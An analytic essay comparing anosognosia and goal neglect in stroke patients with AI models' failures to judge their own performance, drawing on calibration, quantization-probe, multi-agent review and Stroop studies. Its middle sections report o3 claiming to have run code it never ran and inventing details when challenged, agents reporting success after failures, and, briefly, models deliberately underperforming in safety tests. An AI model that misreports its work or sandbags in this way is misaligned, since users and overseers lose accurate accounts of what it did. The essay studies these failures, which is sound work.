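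A model could also raise its score by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to its answers. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and its success here did not match its ranking in the Delegate Game. Knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer appear to be separate skills, so a single score for "self-awareness" would mislead, as would a single score for a patient's awareness of all her deficits.

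### Did you get it right?

Unlike Barkan and colleagues, Cash and colleagues asked both bedside questions and put them to people as well. In one study, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions designed to be hard to look up. Each question asked whether a true value was more or less than a given number, so guessing would get 11 right on average. They estimated their scores before and after the round, without feedback, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each chatbot did this 100 times.

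| | Correct (of 22) | Estimate before | Estimate after | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Gemini's estimate of its score was the least accurate and became less accurate after it answered the questions, but it was better than people at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Haiku's final estimate was nearly correct, but it could not tell which of its answers were right. Sonnet was underconfident both before and after answering. Most results in the series showed overconfidence, but describing chatbots simply as overconfident leaves out much of what happened.

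Bittel reported that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the picture-guessing game, in which Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. But in the trivia study, the people began well calibrated and became too pessimistic, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores.

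Cash and colleagues explain the picture-guessing result by the kinds of evidence available for judging one's own performance. People can use the nature of the task, the circumstances, or how it felt to do it. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Daniel Oppenheimer argues that AI lacks the feeling that one question was easy and another hopeless. That may be right, but the data show only that some chatbots did not correct themselves. Ackerman's results suggest that a model can hold some information about its own uncertainty whether or not it feels anything, and Haiku and Sonnet somehow improved their estimates.

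These chatbots are old, and the quiz had only 22 questions. Barkan and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool uses, such as running a command, allowed per repair. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool use, and after submitting their work they estimated whether the repair had succeeded. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest at the task, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models' estimates distinguished successful repairs from failed ones significantly better at the end than at the first step.

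The Sonnet models' confidence rose both on repairs that eventually succeeded and on those that failed, but faster on the successes. The gap widened early in the work, which improved discrimination between the two, and later closed. Working through a task seems to have raised confidence whether or not the progress was real. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers. Several Sonnet models did improve when asked to reflect on what they had submitted, so some relevant information was available at the end that had not informed their earlier estimates.

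### Did you do it at all?

Gemini's estimate of 14.4 sketches was an error of judgement, because nobody had told it the answers. C.C. made a different kind of mistake when she claimed to have touched the examiner's finger, because she reported an event that had not happened. Examiners can easily count such false reports from an AI agent by checking them against its log, as they would check a patient's account against an informant's. If an agent claims in 80 of 100 runs to have tested its work, and the log shows no test in 20 of those 80, then a quarter of its claims are false. Examiners should separately count runs in which the tests failed and the agent reported success, because those reports contradict a result that was in the agent's input.

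Oppenheimer's anecdote falls short of this standard. He asked a chatbot how to submit a paper to a journal and told it to double-check its answer. It replied that it had done so and was confident, but the answer was wrong. Nobody can tell from the conversation whether it checked anything.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems, found a clearer case in April 2025 when it tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When testers questioned such claims, the model often invented more details to defend them, which resembles C.C.'s remark that she never makes any noise. The testers were looking for such behaviour, so their examples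 show that it happened but not how often ordinary users would see it.

Transluce pointed out that o3's private reasoning from earlier turns does not stay in its input, so when a user asks how it got a number, the model no longer has any record of the work. It may then describe a calculation it never did, because such questions are usually followed by an account of a real calculation. Training that rewards finished-looking reports could encourage the same answer. A missing record is a familiar cause of false reports in patients with amnesia who confabulate, but it would be an unusual one in anosognosia, where a patient can make a false report about her arm while it lies still in front of her.

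The remedies would differ too, since putting the log back in the input would help an agent that has lost it but not one that misreports a log it can read. Few users can tell which problem they are facing, because an ordinary chat window shows the agent's claim but not the log.

### Whether a model has a prediction to mistake for an event

According to the comparator account, C.C. had an intention, a command and a prediction. In the o3 conversations there was no command, because the model had no tool to send one to. There is no evidence that it predicted a result and mistook the prediction for a real one. It may only have been writing a description. The word "anosognosia" fits the outward behaviour, but the comparator account, the best-developed theory of one part of anosognosia, doesn't explain it.

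The theory fits some situations better. The program that runs an agent's commands has to stop the model's output after each one. If it doesn't, the model continues with the most likely text, which is a plausible result of the command. That invented result stays in the input, and every later step can build on it. The prediction has taken the place of the event, and this requires no faulty comparator because the real result never arrives to be compared.

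An agent may also treat its plan as evidence that it acted. If it wrote "next I will run the tests", that sentence is still in its input when it writes the closing message, and it might report the tests as run. Researchers could test this with a version of Fotopoulou and colleagues' experiment. In half the runs, the agent would announce and issue a command that a faulty tool silently drops. In the other half, it would learn that a separate program was responsible for the same step, which would also silently fail. If the agent's closing message said the step was done more often after its own announcement, intention would be shaping the report, as it did in the patients. Equal rates would suggest that the agent was writing whatever such reports normally contain. Another set of runs should return a visible error, because the patients' most striking mistake was to report that a hand had moved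 despite seeing it stay still.

The comparator account is less useful for explaining how a system judges what it can do. C.C.'s belief that she could move her arm extended beyond her last movement, which is why Pacella and colleagues added networks for revising beliefs. The contractor experiment seems closer to that part of their account. The models saw their failures in plain text, and many became more cautious, but all of them continued to overestimate their chances of success. However, their estimates were already too high at the first offer, before they had seen any failures, and unlike stroke patients, they had no memory of a healthier self. They may have started from a general expectation that a capable system succeeds at programming tasks, and then corrected it too little.

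## Whether the failure is registered inside but left out of the report

An agent that reports success after a failure may have no information about the failure, or it may have the information and leave it out. Neurologists face the same question when a patient insists that she can move her paralysed arm but avoids tasks that need two hands. They use the term "implicit awareness" for knowledge of a deficit that shows in what patients do but not in what they say, and they can test for it without asking about the paralysis. With a language model, researchers can also examine the internal representations directly, but they then have to decide how to interpret any trace of a fault they find.

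### Patients whose actions contradict their denials

Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, tested implicit awareness by having 12 patients with anosognosia for paralysis grasp a large, heavy object. People who plan to lift such an object with both hands place the right hand on its right side, but they place it nearer the centre if they expect no help from the left hand. Five of the 12 patients showed implicit awareness while still denying their paralysis.

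Some patients could also recognise limits in another person that they missed in themselves. Moro and colleagues asked them whether they could get dressed, drive a car or light a gas cooker. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they asked the same questions about a paralysed patient sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. Four patients overestimated only their own abilities, and seven overestimated the other patient's too.

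Implicit awareness is not the rule, however. *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2010) describes 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage who were given a questionnaire about their abilities and a set of practical tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Awareness in speech and awareness in action did not always match, but the patients with anosognosia tended to approach the tasks as if they could use both hands.

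The errand choice test, in which patients pick the easier of two pictured tasks, gives a rough idea of how often patients' choices disagree with what they say. Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, compared it with self-ratings in 71 patients with a weak or paralysed arm. About 25% were unaware of their weakness on both tests. Another 21% overrated their abilities but chose tasks as if they knew about the weakness, so nearly half of those who overrated themselves made sensible choices. A further 6% rated themselves accurately but chose tasks as if they were unaware. The researchers worry most about this last group, because they admit the weakness but may still attempt something dangerous.

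Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The self-rating test counted even mild overestimation as unawareness, while the choice test had a strict cut-off, so a mildly unaware patient could fail the first and pass the second. The paper also cites a 1995 report by Ramachandran, whose anosognosic patients consistently chose two-handed tasks. He concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis.

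Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, used reaction times to look for hidden knowledge of paralysis. They tested 14 patients with paralysis after right-hemisphere damage, seven of whom denied the paralysis. Each patient had to finish sentences with an unrelated word, which meant suppressing the obvious one. In an invented example, a patient who hears "After the stroke he could not move his..." might say "teapot" instead of "arm". Some sentences concerned paralysis, some concerned other unpleasant subjects, and some were neutral.

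Fotopoulou and colleagues found that, relative to patients who were aware of their paralysis, those who denied it were slowed more by sentences about paralysis than by other unpleasant sentences. When they rated the same sentences on another occasion, they said the ones about paralysis had no bearing on them. Six of these seven patients showed this pattern individually. The seventh had more damage to the surface of the brain, mostly in the frontal lobes. Distress in general cannot explain the delay, because the other sentences were unpleasant too.

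The delay is not a simple measure of knowledge, because the aware patients also knew that they were paralysed and these sentences slowed them less. King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010) describes the unaware patients as having stored information about their disability unconsciously, and Fotopoulou speaks there of experiences "purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten". The delay may have a simpler explanation. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which words about paralysis distracted anosognosic patients more than healthy people, and suggests that the patients had recently learned the associations in daily life. Someone who spends weeks on a stroke ward hears a lot about paralysis, and could react to the word without having registered that his own arm is paralysed.

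*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* lists partial awareness, denial, coping and non-conscious processing among the possible explanations of such results. The tests don't decide between them, and the groups are small. But the tests do set a standard for evidence of hidden knowledge, because in every case that evidence is an effect on behaviour, either a hand moving towards the centre or a delayed answer.

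### Asking a quantized model about its own weights

Izawa and colleagues looked for a similar split in language models after introducing a fault by quantizing the weights, the values a model learns in training. Quantizing rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 different values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight only 16. If the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7, 16 levels spaced 0.1 apart cover that range, and a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. This rounding introduces a small error into almost every weight in the model.

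Izawa and colleagues used three methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four openly available models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest level. The other two, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

They then asked the models whether anyone had modified them, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions, with the answer options in different orders, so that a habit of picking option A would not be mistaken for knowledge. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

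The answers were nearly useless. Even the unmodified models often described themselves wrongly, so Izawa and colleagues looked for changes in the answers as precision fell. They found no meaningful change between 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied too much between quantization methods to show a trend. In another version of the test, each model first saw its own answer to an ordinary question, so that it could judge itself by its work. This did not help the models, although some patients regain awareness when they watch a video of themselves.

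When the 8-bit models report nothing unusual, they miss the change in their number format, but most of them have lost almost no ability. On two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average scores of three of the four models moved by no more than 0.2 points. The fourth, Gemma-3-27B, lost 6 to 8 points on average, nearly all of it under AWQ. The 4-bit versions are better examples of a real deficit. Simple rounding cut Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, from 69.1% to 25.8%.

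The questions also differ from a neurologist's. Izawa and colleagues asked models only about their weights, whereas an examiner asks C.C. whether she can raise her arm. A patient fully aware of her paralysis might not know that a clot has blocked an artery in her brain. The results from Izawa and colleagues show that models fail to report a change in their weights, but not whether the models misjudge its effect on their performance. A closer copy of the bedside interview would have each version of the model predict its own test score, as Barkan and colleagues had models predict their success at programming.

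### A strong trace inside and almost none in the text

Izawa and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a model's internal representations, to find out whether the information was missing or merely unreported. They gave the same 3,000 questions to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model and trained probes to identify the version from its internal activity. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

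Before the first quantized layer, the probes did no better than guessing. Immediately after it, a probe that read the activity at the end of the question was right almost every time, and accuracy stayed above 80% even in the final layers. The representation at any point is a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Probes given only the direction did as well as probes given the full representation, while those given only the length peaked at about 60%, so quantization had changed more than the overall strength of the activity.

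The models' answers contained almost no information about which version had written them. Izawa and colleagues fed the answers of all three versions into the unquantized model and trained probes on the resulting activity to identify the version. Accuracy was just under 40%. In Gemma-3-27B, the best probe recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones.

They next trained the unquantized models on 42,000 examples to spot quantized writing. The models barely improved at judging a single text. A reader of one slightly worse answer can't know how good it would otherwise have been. When the models saw texts from different versions side by side, they could pick out the 4-bit text over 85% of the time, but they still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit ones.

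| Source of the evidence | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity, just after the first quantized layer | nearly 100% | 33% |
| Probe on the models' written answers | just under 40% | 33% |
| Trained model, one text to judge | 35–39% | 33% |
| Trained model, two texts to compare | 58–64% | 50% |
| Trained model, three texts to compare | 61–63% | 33% |
| Trained read-out from internal activity, quantization method seen in training | 100% | 33% |

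The read-out in the last row was a small set of extra weights that Izawa and colleagues attached to all three versions of a model. They trained it to make each version state its own bit-width in answer to the same question. Since the input text was identical, the right answer could only come from differences inside the versions. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and reached 100% on all 80 wordings of the question, including 20 not used in training. As a check, they trained the same read-out on three identical 16-bit copies of a model, and its accuracy never rose above chance.

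The read-out failed on quantization methods it had not been trained on. It labelled every 8-bit model made with AWQ or simple rounding as 16-bit. Accuracy fell sharply even when the method stayed the same and only the number of weights sharing a scale changed. Training on two methods did not help with a third. The add-on had learned which label to attach to which pattern but not what the labels meant, and the read-out did not carry over properly to related questions either. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions answered more often that they were quantized or modified, but so did the untouched 16-bit ones.

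### Whether a trace counts as registering a fault

Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models contain a signal but lack the circuitry to read it out. They compare this with anosognosia, in which the brain may process a signal without including it in what the patient reports about herself. However, they acknowledge that models probably never had monitoring circuits to lose.

The comparison overstates what the signal shows. A brain scan can clearly show the damage from a large stroke, but that doesn't mean the patient is aware of it. Any change to the weights alters the first layer's output, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn to recognise the change. The probes worked on 8-bit models whose test scores had not changed, so they were detecting the rounding, not a loss of ability. Their failure on new rounding methods also suggests this, since a signal that the model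 is working badly should not depend on which algorithm did the rounding.

The patient who grasps a heavy object near the centre provides stronger evidence, because information about his arm changes what he does. The quantized models neither reported the fault nor, so far as the experiments show, adjusted to it. The tests could have missed such an effect, because Izawa and colleagues studied no model above 32 billion parameters and switched off step-by-step reasoning, which might help a model notice its own mistakes. They suggest letting models reason about their internal state before answering, or teaching a model what its unquantized state is like so that it can detect any departure from it.

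### Contradictions split among five agents

Fukui studied faults in documents, not in a model, and his private transcripts show more directly what agents had noticed before they wrote their reports. He planted 16 contradictions in four documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. Each contradiction was between two sections that were acceptable when read alone. In the software licence, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent disputes over termination to the Tokyo District Court.

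He ran ten model configurations. Five were from Anthropic, including one model run both with and without extended reasoning, and one each came from OpenAI, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. In one condition, a single agent reviewed the whole document. In the other, a program divided the sections among five worker agents and combined their reviews into one report. Nobody told the workers that the document had been divided. A separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked each report against the answer key.

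Nine of the ten configurations could do the task alone, missing between 20.6% and 38.1% of the contradictions. With the document divided, they missed between 73.8% and 100%. Fukui measures the loss as

loss = 1 − (detection rate when divided ÷ detection rate alone)

For Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the loss was 1 − (26.2 ÷ 76.9), or 65.9%, the smallest of the nine. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each lost 100%. The tenth configuration, Llama 3.3, missed 95.6% of the contradictions even when it worked alone, so it had almost no ability to begin with.

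### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can catch more contradictions by getting better at telling faulty documents from sound ones, or by raising the alarm on less evidence. Signal-detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of contradictions that a reviewer flags and *F* the share of checks on clean documents that produce a false alarm. Then

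sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. A sensitivity of 0 means that the reviewer flags faulty and clean documents equally often. A high criterion means that the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before saying anything.

Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning flagged 42 of 160 contradictions and raised 9 false alarms in 96 checks. After a standard correction for small counts, *H* is 0.264 and *F* is 0.098, which give *z* values of −0.63 and −1.29. Its sensitivity is −0.63 + 1.29 = 0.66, and its criterion is ½ × (0.63 + 1.29) = 0.96.

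Four of the ten configurations had a sensitivity at or below zero when the document was divided, and for them the criterion means nothing. These are the other six:

| Model | Missed alone | Missed when divided | False alarms when divided | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
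| Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.55 | 2.29 |

Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 with reasoning, sensitivity barely rose while the criterion fell by almost half. He concludes from this that the later models mainly raise alarms more readily. Anthropic's models also raised false alarms seven times as often as the other companies' models, in 21 of 480 checks compared with 3 of 480.

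The trend is less consistent than he sometimes suggests. The criterion rose before it fell, and sensitivity dropped to 0.12 and then recovered, so a comparison starting with Sonnet 4.6 would suggest real improvement in the later models. The counts are also very small. Two more false alarms would have cut Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity from 0.59 to below 0.25, and Gemini's 0.55 depends on three detections out of 160.

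### Fukui's case for anosodiaphoria

At two fixed points in every run, Fukui asked each agent for private notes, which he kept separate from the report. In their notes from the run with Opus 4.7 on the software licence, the agents came close to diagnosing the contract. One wrote that its faults were "not three or four issues, it's one posture expressed in four registers". Another observed that the contract looked mutual but was one-sided, and that this was visible only to someone who compared sections 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11. In the closing exchange, the agents called the contract "a beautiful artifact, in a grim way" and approved the team's work. Much of their concern was about whether the group had been fair to an absent colleague called Emma.

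Fukui contrasts this with a run in which Grok-4 reviewed the same contract. Working alone, Grok-4 had flagged two of the four contradictions. In the divided run the contradictions never came up, and the agents' last exchanges concerned the politics of their own group. Fukui calls the Opus agents' behaviour anosodiaphoria, not anosognosia, because on his reading they had seen the fault. He also rejects the label of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, because leaving out the contradictions would have pleased nobody in the run.

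These quotations leave it unclear whether the agents had noticed a contradiction or only an unfair contract. The answer key lists clauses that cannot both hold, such as the two on where to settle a dispute, but the passages Fukui quotes mention no such conflict.

After the language-model judge proved unreliable, Fukui tried to count such runs with a keyword search for phrases of reassurance. The search failed because these phrases are common in ordinary work. "Resolved" appeared in sentences that were raising a problem, and one model produced dozens of all-clear phrases in a single run, mostly about matters that were fine. Fukui rejected human raters as a standard because they might share the blind spot he was studying. The evidence for the behaviour is therefore a few transcripts, though he has released every run in which the agents missed all four contradictions.

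### Divided information as the simpler explanation

Suppose one worker reviews the arbitration clause and another reviews the Tokyo clause. Each finds its own clause sensible, so the combined report contains two favourable reviews and misses the contradiction between the clauses. This can happen without any failure of awareness or concern, because neither worker saw both clauses. A law firm would miss the same things if it divided the contract among junior lawyers in this way and simply stapled their memos together.

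Most of the evidence fits this account. The loss appeared with models from every company, and extended reasoning did not remove it. Fukui attributes the loss to the division of the document and uses "anosodiaphoria" only for what some agents did afterwards. The reports sound confident because workers who don't know that they hold only part of a document have no reason to warn that someone should compare the parts.

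A labeling error in the experiment briefly put this account in doubt. Fukui's software had carried over section labels from an earlier project, so the workers' assignments named sections that did not match the real documents, and the agents might have failed because their instructions made no sense. He found the error in an audit before submission. Runs in which workers complained about the mismatch did no worse than the others, but that is only indirect evidence. He corrected the labels for two of the documents and, after deciding how he would interpret the result, ran Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning 52 more times. A single agent found 70 of 80 contradictions, and the divided team found 12 of 80.

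The repeat covered one model and half of the documents. The divided teams found 25% of the contradictions in the clinical specification but only 5% in the fund prospectus. Fukui suggests that some contradictions in the clinical document may have fallen within one worker's share, which seems to conflict with his statement that he had checked that every contradiction was split. If he is right, detection improved when one worker had all the relevant information, as the simpler account predicts.

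Divided information explains the Opus run less completely. Fukui describes the workers as reviewing their sections independently, but one agent's notes drew on five sections, so it had evidently learned about more than its own share. A more direct experiment could test whether such knowledge reaches the final report. The experimenter would add a sentence to one worker's review stating that two named clauses contradict each other, then count how often the final report omits this warning. If the reports often omitted it, that would support Fukui's reading. If they nearly always included it, the earlier omission probably came from missing information. The scoring would also have to change, because Fukui's judge read only the first 8,000 characters of each report and would have missed a warning near the end of a long one.

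### The dispute over privileged access

These experiments are part of a wider disagreement about whether a language model can learn anything about itself that an outsider could not. Philosophers call this ability privileged access. People ordinarily have it for a headache, which they notice without watching their own behaviour. But someone who concludes he must be tired because he has been snapping at his colleagues is using evidence that his colleagues have too.

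The difference suggests a test in which model A predicts its own answers to new questions, and model B, after studying many of A's past answers, predicts them too. If A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, A may be using information that B could not get from those past answers. If both are right 70% of the time, A's accuracy can be explained without access to its own internal states. *Strangers to Themselves* made a similar comparison and found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them.

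Izawa and colleagues cite earlier research for and against introspection in language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, reports evidence that models can detect when researchers interfere with their internal activity. Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Looking inward*, report evidence that models can predict their own future outputs. By contrast, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language*, found no privileged access in a range of openly available models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish real introspection from surface pattern matching.

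The survey also describes an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models guessing their own temperature did no better than models guessing another's, and their guesses shifted with the wording of the question.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest because they concern different states. A model might detect a disturbance that researchers have put into its activity and still have no special knowledge of its own grammar. Binder and colleagues' title also claims only that models "can learn" about themselves, which is compatible with finding that most models have not.

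The trained read-out answers part of the objection from Singh and colleagues. Its three versions of a model received the same text, so the answer had to depend on each version's internal state. A user who reads the output could not match the read-out, but an engineer with a probe could, so the access is privileged only in relation to people who cannot inspect the model's internals. The read-out also covers only three labels and one method of quantization, which is very little self-knowledge. Izawa and colleagues note that more self-knowledge could help reveal tampering but could also allow a model to recognise its own condition and deliberately underperform in a safety test.

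An experiment modelled on the patient studies would not rely on verbal reports. Researchers could give a 16-bit model and its damaged 4-bit version the same sums and let each model either work out a sum itself or use a calculator for a small penalty. Like the patient who moves his hand towards the centre of a heavy object, a model with implicit awareness would use the calculator more after the damage, mainly for the kinds of sum it had become worse at, even if it still reported that nothing was wrong. A general rise in calculator use would be weaker evidence, since damage can make a model's choices erratic without giving it any information about itself.

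## Whether AI systems can state a rule and still fail to follow it

An AI system can usually repeat an instruction from its input word for word. If it breaks the instruction anyway, something has gone wrong between stating the instruction and acting on it. Neurologists have studied this gap in patients since the 1960s, and their experiments show how to distinguish it from forgetting, misunderstanding and inability.

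### Patients who know the rule and break it

For *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting* (1963), the Montreal neuropsychologist Brenda Milner tested patients who had had part of the brain removed to treat epilepsy. They sorted cards printed with coloured shapes under four key cards. The rule was to match by colour, shape or number, but the examiner told them only whether each choice was right or wrong. After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changed the rule without telling them. Patients who had lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes discovered fewer rules than patients who had lost tissue elsewhere, mainly because they kept sorting by a rule that no longer worked. Clinicians call this perseveration. Later studies have weakened the link between low scores and frontal damage, but perseveration is still a recognisable kind of error.

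Milner noticed that some patients could say what the test required but did not use that knowledge when sorting. In a 1964 review of frontal damage, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described this as a dissociation between knowing and doing.

In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues tested the gap between knowing a rule and following it more exactly. Pairs of characters, some letters and some digits, appeared side by side on a screen. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore the digits. Near the end of each run, a plus sign meant they should read the remaining letters from the right, and a minus sign meant they should read them from the left. Some participants read the letters without trouble and ignored the sign, but could still explain it correctly afterwards. Duncan called this goal neglect. He found it in patients with frontal damage and also in healthy people with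 low scores on reasoning tests, so it is not by itself a sign of injury. Benson's patient at the water fountain did something similar, though he was also motivated by thirst.

People who fail to follow an instruction often do something familiar instead. According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, behaviour after prefrontal damage tends to default to frequently performed actions. In one study it describes, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes had trouble finding their way to new destinations, and when they failed, they often ended up at a familiar one.

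Duncan's participants could explain the instruction, so they had not forgotten or misunderstood it, and their fluent reading showed that they could do the basic task. A language model's ability to repeat an instruction proves less, because the instruction is normally still in its input and copying is easy for these models. The six main models that De Langis and colleagues tested could repeat 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. Evidence of a dysexecutive failure in a model therefore has to come mostly from testing whether the model can do the task when no habit competes with it, and whether its wrong answers are the ones the habit would produce.

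### How habits compete and a supervisor intervenes

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed an influential explanation of such failures in a paper that circulated in 1980 and appeared in print in 1986. They argued that most everyday actions run without supervision. Each familiar action has a schema, a learned routine for carrying it out, and what a person sees or has just done activates the matching schemas. Conflicting schemas inhibit one another, and the strongest takes control if it passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this automatic process contention scheduling.

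Competition between schemas selects actions poorly when a task is new, when something has gone wrong, or when someone has to resist a strong habit. Norman and Shallice proposed that a supervisory attentional system then intervenes. It works indirectly by strengthening some schemas and weakening others, and the schemas then compete as before. *Working Memory Capacity, Inhibitory Control and the Role of L2 Proficiency* describes Green's version for bilingual people, in which the supervisor ensures that they speak in the intended language.

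The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, illustrates this. Suppose the strengths have the following invented values and the threshold is 0.3.

| What the person sees | Supervision | Strength of "read the word" | Strength of "name the colour" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE in red ink | None | 0.8 | 0.4 | "Blue" |
| BLUE in red ink | Weak (shifts each by 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | "Blue" |
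| BLUE in red ink | Strong (shifts each by 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.7 | "Red" |
| XXXX in red ink | None | 0 | 0.4 | "Red" |

A person with a weak supervisor can therefore name colours well until a conflicting word interferes. The model also explains why the same damage can make people both rigid and distractible. They are rigid because a weak supervisor cannot dislodge a strong schema, such as sorting by colour after ten successes. When no schema is strong, they are distractible, because anything in the room can activate one, as the buffet did for Lhermitte's patient.

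### Naming colours in long lists

The Stroop experiment by Patel, Wang and Fan tests whether AI models can follow an instruction that conflicts with a habit. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of lists of between one and 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* gives GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched words as 91% for lists of five, 57% for ten and 15% for 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22% for 20 words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% for 20 and 24% for 40. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

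Dolan reports much lower accuracy, 1% for GPT-4o on lists of 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude on lists of 40. These figures probably come from lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, since the PNAS Nexus paper reports that accuracy on the mismatched words in such lists fell to nearly zero.

The other conditions help to identify the cause, because each keeps some of the task's demands and removes others.

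| Task | Demands | Accuracy on long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Read the words and ignore the colours | Long list, legible words | Near-perfect |
| Name the colours of strings of X's | Long list, colour vision | Nearly perfect |
| Name the colours of matching words | Long list, colour vision | Excellent |
| Name the colours of mismatched words | Long list, colour vision, resisting the word | 15% and 24% at 40 words |
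| Name the colours of the mismatched words in mixed lists | As above, with a habit that is right for some items | Near zero |

The near-zero scores are the most informative because they show that the models were systematically wrong. With five possible colours, random answers would be correct a fifth of the time. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words. In a mixed list, reading also gives the right answer for every matching word, so those items give a model no reason to stop.

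Norman and Shallice's model predicts this pattern when supervision is weak. Their supervisor is a soft constraint, because it changes the strength of competing schemas without switching any of them off. People are slower on mismatched words and sometimes make mistakes. This complicates Patel's contrast between the soft constraint of a transformer and the hard constraint of executive control. On Norman and Shallice's account, people would differ from transformers in how much weight the instruction gets and how well it keeps that weight as the list grows.

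The study's clearest example of a model knowing what to do but not doing it is weaker evidence than the scores. In January 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten mismatched words with no instructions. According to PNAS Nexus, the model identified the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got three of the ten wrong. Recognising a famous test is different from accepting a rule, and the researchers had not given the model a rule. Asking the model what it was supposed to do, straight after a bad list, would be closer to Duncan's procedure.

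### Length, eyesight and size

One reason length might matter is that the attention operation divides a fixed total of weight among the fragments of text in the input. Suppose, for simplicity, that the instruction gets five times as much weight as each word in the list. With five words it gets 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or half the total. With 40 words it gets 5 ÷ (5 + 40), or 11%. A real transformer has many attention operations with learned weights, so the dilution need not be so severe. But dilution alone can't explain the result, because the lists of X's were just as long and caused hardly any errors. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that the models were completely correct only with the X's, so words seem to have caused some errors even when they matched their colours. The best interpretation is that a longer list weakens the instruction, and the models then fall back on their habit of reading the words.

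Faulty perception is harder to rule out. Models that accept images convert each picture into numbers before the language part processes it. The X's show that this conversion preserves colour in general, but a written word might still distort the record of its own colour. The language part would then never receive the information it needed.

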